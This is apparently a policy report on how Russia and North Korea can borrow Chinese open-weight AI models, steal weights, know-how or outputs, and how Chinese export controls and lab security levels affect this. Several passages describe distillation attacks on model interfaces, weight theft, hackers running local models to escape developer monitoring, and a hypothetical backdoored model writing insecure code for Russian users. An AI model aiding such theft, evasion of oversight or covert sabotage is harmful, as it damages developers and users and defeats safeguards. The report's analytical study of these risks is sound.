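# How states behind in AI could respond: borrowing, theft and military threats

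## What a state behind in AI lacks, and what it may want

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Nearly everyone else buys or downloads what they make. This includes Russia and North Korea, but unlike most other customers, they have nuclear weapons and a long quarrel with the United States. Neither can build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given date. In this report, a leader is a state whose companies build such models, and a laggard is a state that cannot build them. Any laggard can try to get AI from others, and one with nuclear weapons can also try to threaten the leaders.

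### What AI capability consists of

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and models released this way are called open-weight. The companies with the strongest American models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models.

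The other ingredients are harder to copy than a file. Compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run a model, consists mainly of specialised chips, which have to be shipped across borders, and the electricity to power them. Algorithms, the methods that turn compute into a good model, spread through published papers and through people who change jobs. A country can lose skilled people faster than it can train new ones. Much of the data on the internet is open to everyone, but recordings from a war belong to whoever is fighting it. Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that the war in Ukraine gives Russia's army data that nobody else has, which may improve its weapons but does not ease its shortage of chips.

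A state can have all of this and still get little from it if nobody uses the models. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Vladimir Putin's administration, thinks that how a country uses a model now matters far more than how good the model is, according to the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва in *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. This opinion is convenient for an official whose country is short of chips, but it has some merit, and it matters for what a state behind in AI should try to get.

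The relative importance of each ingredient has changed. 凤凰网's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Russia whose title means "the vanished great power", notes that in 2012 a laboratory of a dozen or so people could change the direction of the field, and that eight authors wrote the 2017 paper that today's language models are based on. Training a frontier model now takes hundreds of thousands of top chips, a national network of data centres and tens of billions of dollars. The commentary compares this to high-speed rail, where a few scholars can write the paper but only an industrial state can build the line.

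Much of what follows depends on the difference between training a model and running one. Training produces the model's weights. It occupies a very large cluster of chips for weeks or months, and the developer must first run many smaller experiments to find out what works. German Gref, head of the state-owned bank Sberbank, made much the same point at a technology conference, saying that the winner is whoever can run a great many experiments in parallel, Говорит Москва reported. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means computing answers with weights that no longer change. One answer takes little computing power, but the total needed grows with the number of users. A state that has the weights of a good model but few chips can therefore serve a ministry or a hacking unit long before it can serve an economy.

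Training and inference can also call for different chips. Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, designed its Ascend 950PR mostly for inference, particularly the step in which a model reads its prompt, according to Tom's Hardware. Its training chip, the 950DT, was not due to ship until the last quarter of 2026. A buyer who could get only the 950PR would find it easier to run existing models than to train new ones. Small models need very little hardware for inference. Sberbank, also called Sber, claims that its compact model GigaChat 4 37B runs on one or two graphics cards and even on an ordinary laptop, according to BusinessWire India's *Sber Unveils Next Generation of GigaChat 4* (2026).

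### Where Russia stands

Russia makes no advanced chips. Its companies train on supercomputers from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which use older Nvidia processors, and US sanctions have since halted imports of newer ones (Bryanski, *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, Reuters, November 2026). The largest of these machines to appear on the TOP500, the world ranking of supercomputers, is Chervonenkis, which belongs to Yandex, Russia's biggest internet company. In June 2025 it ranked 79th, at 29.42 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) (The Moscow Times, 2025). By August 2026 it had dropped out of the top hundred (凤凰网). The ranking is a rough guide, since owners choose whether to enter their machines and the test is not an AI workload, but nobody suggests that Russia is hiding a large modern cluster.

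Dmitry Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, has complained that the United States and China hold 90% of the world's AI capacity. NewsInfo's *ИИ требует не умов, а видеокарт* ("AI needs graphics cards, not brains") repeats the figure without giving its origin, so his complaint is better evidence of alarm among Russian officials than of the exact share.

The war has made Russia's position worse. Ukrainian drones struck several Russian data centres in the autumn of 2026, including three of Yandex's and one that Sberbank was developing, according to *Війна в Україні фактично "ховає" великі амбіції Росії у сфері ШІ*, the Ukrainian agency УНІАН's summary of New York Times reporting. Putin then approved a plan to build data centres in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, which are far from the front and have worked-out mines that could shelter them.

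The best domestic model is probably GigaChat 4, which Sber unveiled on 26 November 2026 and published with open weights. In its announcement, carried by ITWeb as *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives*, Sber reports a score of 87 points on general tasks, level with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 86 in Russian conversation, against 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. No independent test seems to have checked Sber's numbers yet. Sber compared its model with four Chinese models and one from the French company Mistral, but no American ones.

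Gref put Russian models about six months behind Chinese ones and said he feared that the lag would persist. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reports that Oreshkin has allowed for a lag of 6 to 12 months, while also placing Russia among the leaders with the United States and China. Outside measurements of slightly older models are less favourable. Xataka's *Rusia es la gran desaparecida de la carrera de la IA*, a Spanish article from 2026, looked at the published test results of GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, then about three months old, and found it level with Chinese models from December 2024 and April 2025, which would make the lag about a year or more. Late in 2025 the best Russian model ranked only 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, according to To Vima. GigaChat 4 may have narrowed the gap. Gref's estimate was of the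 lag behind China, and the American frontier is further ahead.

What acquisition could do for Russia depends on why it is behind, and people disagree about the cause. Gref blames a lack of compute. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights, dependent courts and the absence of political competition. His best evidence is Nebius, a company that left Russia. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set it up in the Netherlands, and it won a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Its second supercomputer reaches 338 petaflops, more than ten times Chervonenkis's figure. The founder and much of the know-how were Russian, so Russia had talent at the start but lacked a setting in which foreign customers and suppliers would deal with a company. Kiselev grants that sanctions are part of that setting. His broader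 claim, that a regime run by a small circle is bound to stagnate technologically, is harder to accept with China in second place.

Russia is also short of money. The Russian technology investor Stepan Gershuni, whom УНІАН quotes from the same New York Times report, estimates that a serious competitor would need several billion dollars or even tens of billions, which he says Russian business does not have. If Gershuni and Kiselev are even partly right, a large shipment of chips would give Russia better tools but not an industry that could keep up.

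### Where North Korea stands

North Korea is much further behind. In October 2026 it exhibited what appears to be its first official chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, which Kim Il Sung University and a smartphone company developed. It answers questions about science and technology, and a notice on the screen forbids political or "uncultured" ones. A banner at the exhibition called it a home-grown model. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* says it is more likely built on a foreign open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, though Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* leaves open whether the developers trained anything themselves. The monitoring group 38 North, which spotted the exhibit on state television, sees no large data centres in the country.

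North Korea also has little AI research to build on. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted 161 North Korean publications from 2017 to 2023 that possibly involved AI, ranking the country 145th in the world. The count leaves out domestic journals, and the number of papers is a poor measure of ability.

North Korea is good at using other people's models. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes a North Korean IT worker applying under cover for a job at an AI-focused organisation. He copied the live subtitles of his interview into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in him the same day, all for work on AI. North Korea does not need its own model to get workers into such jobs, which earn foreign currency. Some of the workers also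 have orders to steal their employers' technology.

### The arsenals

The ranking in warheads is very different. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates Russia's usable stockpile at perhaps 4,400, while the head of US Strategic Command says about 4,600. China has around 620, so Russia has about seven times as many warheads as its neighbour despite being behind it in AI. All these figures have become less certain since February 2026, when the last US–Russian arms treaty expired and the official declarations stopped. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), North Korea may have assembled about 60 warheads, has material for at least 30 more, and is speeding up production.

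### Three aims

Public talk about AI and national power tends to be unclear about what a state behind in AI wants. The Kathmandu Post (2025) reported that Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank, in an interview at the bank's annual AI Journey conference, said a new "nuclear club" was forming of countries with their own national language models. He said Russia needs two or three original models for public services, health care and schools because nobody may put confidential information into a foreign one. That reason concerns running a state safely from day to day, which is unrelated to the power to destroy an attacker's cities that nuclear weapons provide.

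A state behind in AI may aim for AI that is good enough for its army, economy and security services, even if it falls well short of the leader's newest model. Russia already meets this standard in some areas. Its army fields AI-guided weapons with smuggled components despite the country's lag in AI development, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, and the authorities use AI for censorship and face recognition. Neighbouring Kazakhstan could reach this aim but no higher one. A bank there has been ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest chips, which would be plenty for useful services but would leave the country far behind the United States. Kazakhstan also has no nuclear weapons to use as a deterrent.

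Matching the leader is a different and far more expensive aim. No state that is behind has managed it, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose a state stole a perfect copy of the best American model but had only enough chips to serve a few hundred users. On the day of the theft, its model would equal the leader's on every test. But its factories and most of its army would see no benefit, and the leader's next release would put the state behind again, no safer than before.

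The remaining aim is safety from a leader that pulls far ahead. North Korea may have this today with almost no AI. It has a chatbot with a list of forbidden topics, and AI has barely touched its economy, but an invader would still face some 60 nuclear warheads. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) reports that the country amended its constitution in May 2026 to make nuclear weapons central to its defence.

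### Four options

A state behind in AI can borrow, by using models that a leader's companies publish or sell. Russia and North Korea increasingly use Chinese ones. It can steal model weights, methods or chips. It can also steal money to pay for chips, computing time and expertise. Or it can threaten military harm to make a leader share its AI, slow down or stop.

Borrowing and stealing are both forms of acquisition, meaning that they bring in AI capability from outside. Stolen money can pay for acquisition, but only if someone agrees to sell. Threats are a form of coercion, which means getting another state to act, or not to act, by threatening harm. A successful threat might reduce the leader's AI capability without adding to the laggard's.

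How much a state behind in AI needs from borrowing, theft or military threats depends on whether a lead in AI gives power over a state with nuclear weapons, and nobody yet knows whether it does. If it gives none, because even a far more capable leading state could not be sure of stopping every warhead, then Russia and North Korea can tolerate being a year or several years behind, much as they tolerate being poorer, and a borrowed model that does the job is enough. But if a long enough lead would let the leading state disarm them or withstand their retaliation, they would be exposed even with a borrowed model that works well, or with a stolen one that the leading state has since overtaken. Moscow and Pyongyang would then have to judge how long their arsenals could still deter an attack.

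## Borrowing China's models

Borrowing, unlike theft, means getting AI capability with the owner's consent. A state can download weights that a developer has published, pay to use a model that stays on the developer's servers, take part in joint research, or receive technical help from a friendly army. The supplier can withdraw its consent, and how much the borrower would then lose depends on what it had borrowed.

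A state that downloads a model can run it with no connection to the developer, train it further on its own documents and remove its refusals. It could not build the next version, because developers usually keep their training data and code to themselves, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out. But nobody can take back the copy it has. According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, copies would also remain online even if a company withdrew a model. The supplier can control only the next release, which it can delay, weaken or withhold.

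With hosted access, the borrower sends its questions over the internet and the developer's computers answer them, so the borrower needs hardly any chips. It can use models whose weights the developer never publishes, and is then no further behind the frontier than the developer's domestic customers. However, the developer can close the account at any moment and read what the borrower sends, which makes hosted access a poor choice for planning a military operation. A cloud company can also combine the two forms by downloading a foreign model and selling access to it at home, which keeps the file in the country.

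Joint research brings in people and methods, so the borrower's remaining lag can't be measured in months. If the partner ends the projects, the borrower's engineers keep what they have learned, just as an army keeps its training after a foreign government stops sending parts and advisers. Armies mostly share things like drone guidance and missile repairs, so military help shouldn't be judged against the newest language model.

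### How far open models trail the frontier

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, which is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found a gap of three months and 7 points, so the gap has not obviously been closing.

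*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, from 3 December 2026, for how long open models took to match scores that closed models already had. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to the others.

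Three or four months is probably the most favourable estimate of the lag. The lag is longer in computer hacking, which matters more to Pyongyang than general knowledge. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch's index of cyber skills in October 2026. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu), and closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier.

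Public tests may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Open models were nearly twice as far behind on the private tests. Part of the difference may come from how the models are run during testing. People who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

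A borrower also needs enough hardware to run the model, which the lag doesn't measure. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is a file of about 1.56 terabytes. It needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 processors, and several machines to serve many people. Tom's Hardware reports that on another general index, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics card was 23 points below. A borrower with few chips has to use a smaller model, so it is further behind than the headline figure.

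The comparison covers only models that outsiders can test. Laboratories use their newest systems before anyone else sees them, and some systems never go on general sale. The gap between the models Russia can download and those an American agency might be using is therefore larger than the measured lag, by an amount outsiders can't determine.

But a state that only wants AI that is good enough may not care much about being months behind. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) summarises, in Japanese, work by the analyst firm RedMonk. RedMonk takes the American models of November 2025 as a rough mark of when AI became far more useful in practice, and judges that open models reached that level in April 2026, or by July at the latest. If that is right, Russia and North Korea can already keep a useful model permanently, provided they have the hardware.

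### What Russia borrows

Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports the best numbers on Russian use, which come from the business daily Kommersant. On Yandex AI Studio, a platform where companies rent models, Yandex's own models processed only 54% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen processed 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%, so Chinese models handled more than a third of the tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, an American open-weight model, processed another 7.5%.

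Use of Chinese models on the platform has grown more than fivefold in a year. On the mobile operator MTS's cloud service, it was eleven times as high in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Market participants told Kommersant that use has grown because Chinese models are now nearly as good as American ones, cost less, and are easier for Russian companies to pay for while sanctions keep many Western firms away.

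The figures cover business customers of a few platforms and leave out ministries and the army. They may understate the appeal of Chinese models, since Yandex has a strong reason to promote its own. The 7.5% for GPT-OSS illustrates a limit of sanctions, which can stop OpenAI from selling to Russia but have little effect on a file that anyone can download.

The main source on military use is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. The report found that Russian developers adapt Llama from Meta, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China into applications for government and the armed forces. This is consistent with Russia's national AI strategy, which names the United States and China as the leaders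 and aims to use foreign models in domestic applications.

Drones show why the army wants the file rather than a subscription. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and any distant server, so the drone's AI has to run on board, on a small chip. CSIS thinks Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. The drones that Ukrainian analysts examined had computers able to run AI software but no components for an operator's control link. A drone's program for recognising vehicles can do its job with far less capability than a frontier model, and a supplier in China or America could not switch it off.

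This practice fits poorly with the official line. In November 2025 Putin said that government administration, the security services and defence must rely only on Russian AI. A draft law of March 2026 would require AI development, training and deployment to take place inside Russia, but it exempts defence and security, where CSIS found Russians building on foreign models. Perhaps officials think that a Qwen model counts as Russian once Russian engineers have adapted it and installed it on Russian machines. They would be right in the sense that Russia could keep running the model on its own.

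Joint research looks less substantial. In early 2025 Sberbank planned joint projects with Chinese researchers, but its deputy head, Vedyakhin, did not say with whom (Bryanski, *Russia's Sberbank plans joint AI research with China as DeepSeek leaps forward*). By July 2026 he had named three areas where talks had led to specific projects: double degrees for AI engineers, common approaches to standards, and work on cybersecurity and "smart cities" (AI Alliance, *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI*, 2026). These projects may be useful, but none gives Russia a share in training a Chinese frontier model.

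Chinese companies also supply infrastructure. Huawei has worked with Russian universities and companies, including Sberbank, on cloud computing and cybersecurity, which gives Russian organisations access to powerful computers. The Chinese and Russian governments announced in February 2024 that they had discussed military AI doctrine. But CSIS describes the relationship as lopsided, with China having the better technology. China has also repeatedly called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials want as few limits as possible. CSIS expects Beijing to keep helping only where doing so serves China's interests.

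Sputnik's *俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026) describes a report on Russian–Chinese cooperation from the Valdai Discussion Club, a Moscow forum where Putin speaks every year. The report argues that open Chinese models suit Russia because Russian developers can run and improve them at home despite a long-standing shortage of compute. It also expresses interest in learning how Chinese engineers run models on a mixture of chips. In return, Russian developers could help Chinese AI products enter the markets of the former Soviet Union, a modest offer given that Chinese models already sell all over the world.

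### What North Korea borrows, and what Russia gives it

If New Atlas is right, the chatbot North Korea exhibited is an adapted foreign model. That would fit the habits of North Korean hackers, who, according to 38 North, usually take the easiest route and have often reused open-source projects from the code-sharing site GitHub with few changes. The hackers now use AI models to write and debug malicious software and to draft convincing emails. Since the third quarter of 2025, North Korean IT workers have increasingly used deepfake images and altered voices to get hired abroad. North Korea's military intelligence agency seems to be setting up AI research units, including Research Center 227, close to the universities that train its hackers.

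Most of what outsiders know about how North Korean hackers use AI comes from AI companies, whose logs show what their users do. According to *The Offline Turn*, by the security newsletter cyberwarrior76 (2026), these companies have closed thousands of accounts linked to North Korea. Foreign companies have thus already cut off the hackers' access to AI many times.

On 9 August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians published evidence that Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group, had installed and run language models on its own server. A model that runs locally sends no logs to its developer, and no company can ban its user. No one has independently verified the claim. cyberwarrior76 considers the evidence credible, but notes that Genians found no sign of the group training or adapting a model itself. Genians also thinks Kimsuky is still learning. The claim is still plausible, because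 the software is free and small models need little hardware.

North Korea may lack the hardware to run large models. A South Korean state think tank, cited by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), says that North Korea uses Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070 for its AI work. The P100 dates from 2016 and has at most 16 gigabytes of memory. Loading Kimi K3 would take about a hundred of them, and the model would run very slowly. If these cards are typical of what North Korea has, it can use small open models but not the best ones, so it is further behind than Russia even though both can download the same files.

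China could change that, and its relations with North Korea are improving. Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026, for the first time since 2019, and agreed with Kim Jong Un to expand political, diplomatic, military and civil exchanges. According to ISW, they did not discuss denuclearisation.

Russia has no frontier AI to lend, but it can share what it has learned from the war in Ukraine. North Korea has supplied Russia with missiles and soldiers for the war. The missiles performed badly in combat at first, but Russian engineers made them more accurate and less likely to fail in flight. ISW thinks North Korea may also be learning from the way Russia combines ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones in one attack to overload air defences.

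Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said in June 2025 that Russia was also helping North Korea to produce long-range attack drones. He had an interest in making the alliance look dangerous, and a year later North Korea had not shown such a drone. If he is right, the help may include some AI, because CSIS reports that Russian engineers have added computer vision for finding targets to some Gerans, Russia's version of an Iranian drone. By 2026 Iran was reportedly using Russian-built Gerans itself.

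That would be a real help to the North Korean army, although ISW doubts that it has the targeting systems to use precise weapons well. The help has little to do with frontier AI. Russia can withhold further designs and parts, but a North Korean factory that has learned to build a drone would keep building it.

### Why China shares, and why it may stop

Chinese companies publish their models' weights mainly to win users. ChinaTalk argues that they started behind the Americans, and that openness brought them trust, worldwide adoption and a brand, though it cost them some revenue. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many models, the Chinese share of companies' token use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to RedMonk figures reported by @IT. Russia also benefits from this openness, although Chinese companies adopted it for reasons that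 have little to do with Russia.

The Chinese state has so far supported the release of open-weight models. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing. He then turned to security and control, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Chinese leaders have insisted on both openness and control for years. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them, though some observers thought Xi's speech had settled the question.

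China also has good reasons to hold back its models. Anyone can use a published model, including people who might attack China. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expects that China will have to accept that some models are dangerous, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. China has an economic motive too, because once its models are among the best in the world, publishing their weights and architecture gives valuable work to competitors.

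Beijing began to act in the summer of 2026. The commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July. On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

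- training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations, more than any released Chinese model had used by 20 October 2026 (the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, according to ChinaTalk);
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, as four Chinese models already did;
- it is among the world's top ten on some recognised measure, such as performance or usage.

The last test could cover almost any model worth borrowing, because rankings differ and a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough.

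The draft also contains large exceptions. It does not cover technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source work, which would let companies export once they have registered, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Less than a week after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, a social media account linked to state television said (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). The ministry says it is not aiming the rules at any particular country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)).

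China's planned export curbs on AI models would exempt hosted access. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but putting it on servers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company would need a licence to install such a model in a Moscow data centre, for example, unless the weights were already public. Beijing would thus supervise only the kind of access that it cannot cut off at will. That makes sense for China, but a borrower worried about dependence would prefer the reverse.

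The draft would ban the export of high-performance AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, for use in defence and other highly sensitive systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). As written, the ban would seem to stop a Chinese company from openly selling such an agent to the Russian defence ministry, but it would not stop Russian engineers from building one on a model they had already downloaded.

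None of the proposed bans or licences was in force on 20 November, five days after the public comment period ended. Registration was already required, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains in *技术出口目录修订* that this covers licensing a model's weights for use abroad. The firm warns companies not to treat the promised exceptions as law before the final list appears. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the episode as Beijing showing that it could shut off the flow of models without doing so now, and the quick registrations support that reading.

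The companies have also been restricting access to their models on their own initiative. Alibaba, whose Qwen has the largest share of any Chinese model on Yandex's platform, kept its top model private for the first time in the spring of 2026, apparently for business reasons (Transpacifica). It later published a version with 2.4 trillion parameters under a licence that restricts commercial use, then released its newest flagship in November without weights. Moonshot also tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and across the industry the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown, @IT reports. Licence terms are unlikely to deter the Russian army, but unpublished weights would be an obstacle.

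Weakened models may matter more to North Korea. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. The model that was only 93 days behind in general ability is therefore less useful to hackers than one would expect from that gap. Hackers may be able to restore some of the lost skill with further training, but that takes expertise and compute, and Kimsuky has not yet shown that it can train a model.

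A state that borrows China's models also depends on the chips and data that China gets from abroad. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, due in November, was already late and might slip into 2027, according to sources cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) ("SI" stands for superintelligence, VOA's term for AI). The sources also said that Moonshot's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its foreign computing. American companies are also trying to stop Chinese laboratories from training on their models' answers. US measures against China can therefore slow Russia down without being aimed at it.

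### What dependence costs

Putin argued against borrowing at Sberbank's AI conference in November 2026. According to Pravda.ru (2026), he said Russia must not again find itself in a situation where "someone presses a button and everything stops working". He was referring to the foreign companies that left Russia and abandoned the businesses that depended on them. He also warned that a program might secretly work against its users, and that a model trained on foreign values could gradually pass them on to millions of people.

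A Russian company that uses a Chinese model through the developer's servers could lose access overnight, either because Beijing wanted something from Moscow or because the developer feared American sanctions. Downloaded weights can't be cut off this way. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing models tomorrow, the copies of Qwen and DeepSeek already in Russian data centres would keep working as before.

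They would, however, become outdated. A borrower that was 93 days behind at the start of December 2026 would be about fifteen months behind a year later if it got no new models and the frontier kept moving. In practice it would look for another supplier. By Raschka's measure the best replacement might be something like Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind, so losing only China's models would put the borrower about three months further behind. This assumes that American companies keep publishing their models' weights, which is uncertain. Meta, whose Llama models Russian developers have used, has not released the weights of its newer Muse Spark.

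Putin's other worries apply to downloaded models as well. Nobody can rule out hidden behaviours by inspecting a model's weights. A developer could in theory train a model to write subtly insecure code when it recognises a Russian user, and careful testing might not reveal this. No such case has come to light in a Chinese model used by Russians, and a Chinese company caught doing this would lose customers everywhere. The concern about values is easier to support. Chinese models learn to say what Chinese censors allow, which may suit the Kremlin on Ukraine but less so on the history of the Russian–Chinese border. Further training can change much of this, but only where developers have noticed the bias.

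Building its own models protects Russia against all of these dangers, but it uses up chips, the resource Russia lacks most. Every chip that trains GigaChat could instead be running Qwen for a hospital or a drone factory. The strongest advocates of building Russian models also sell them. AI Alliance reports that Vedyakhin told a Chinese interviewer that talk of limits on Chinese models only confirmed that Russia was wise to build its own. He may be right, but he was an executive of the bank that makes GigaChat and chairman of the alliance's supervisory board.

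Combining domestic and Chinese models seems the most sensible policy, and it is roughly what Russia is doing. Russia can keep a domestic model in reserve, even a mediocre one, and use downloaded Chinese models wherever they are better. North Korea has less to spend and less to protect, so it borrows almost everything.

Russia and North Korea cannot gain an advantage by borrowing Chinese models. Anyone can download Qwen, including the Ukrainian and South Korean armies, and Alibaba's American rivals have better models. States also cannot borrow models that developers withhold. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and gives selected organisations access for defensive security work. The US government has restricted foreign access to the model because it can find software vulnerabilities by itself. Russia and North Korea will not be given access.

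## Stealing models

Russia and North Korea could instead try to steal a model like Mythos Preview. A thief can copy a model's weights, train another model on its answers, or learn how its developers built it. These methods differ in what the thief must already have and in how long the stolen material stays useful.

### What each theft yields

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, examined this threat, and many people in the field now use its terms. To run the model, the thief needs only its architecture, which is the design of the network that the weights fit into, and enough computing power for inference. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. The thief can then use the model as freely as a downloaded open-weight model, but gets no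 more help from it in building a successor.

In distillation, a copier imitates a strong model by sending it large numbers of questions through its public interface and training its own model on the answers, without breaking into anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes copiers who had the stronger model write out its reasoning step by step, or used it to grade their own model's work. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft stops and ordinary industry practice starts. In this report, distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service counts as theft because the owner has not consented, whatever a court might decide.

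Distillation requires a decent model to start from. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns it detected. If each contained a thousand words, which is a guess, the total would be roughly 100 gigabytes of text. RAND mentions a rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship of 2023, on more than ten terabytes, a hundred times as much. Answers on this scale can improve an existing model but can't replace the bulk of its training. The need for a starting model is a small obstacle for Russia, which could download Qwen and train it on an American model's answers.

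Know-how is the hardest kind of stolen material to use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, compares it with stolen weights, which work immediately, whereas a better training method can improve every model its holder trains from then on. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing that technique before it was published would not have given the thief a model, but it would have given them a lasting advantage in making their own models useful.

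However, the thief needs chips, data and engineers to apply the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without them could sell the method to someone better equipped. That might suit North Korea, which has people inside foreign technology companies but almost no use for a method that needs thousands of chips.

### How quickly the loot ages

A stolen model becomes outdated as fast as a downloaded one. As long as open models trail closed ones by about three months, a state that steals the newest American model gains only about three months over one that downloads an open model. In hacking ability, the lead would be six or seven months. The lead would be longer if the thief took a system that a laboratory was still using only internally, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

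Suppose a state stole the newest flagship model once a year and used nothing else. It would be level with the leader right after each theft and a year behind just before the next, so its average lag would be six months. If it downloaded open models instead, it could stay about three months behind all year. It would do best to use both, but the stolen model would be better for only about a quarter of the year.

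Stolen know-how loses its value less predictably. Some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else finds them. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A stolen method that halves the compute is worth roughly eight months of the field's ordinary progress in algorithms.

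The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If a state learned every new method as soon as it appeared but never added a chip, its disadvantage in training compute would grow fivefold each year, and stealing know-how couldn't make up for that.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, including software flaws, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop.

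| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
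| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all networks, eight independent layers of defence |

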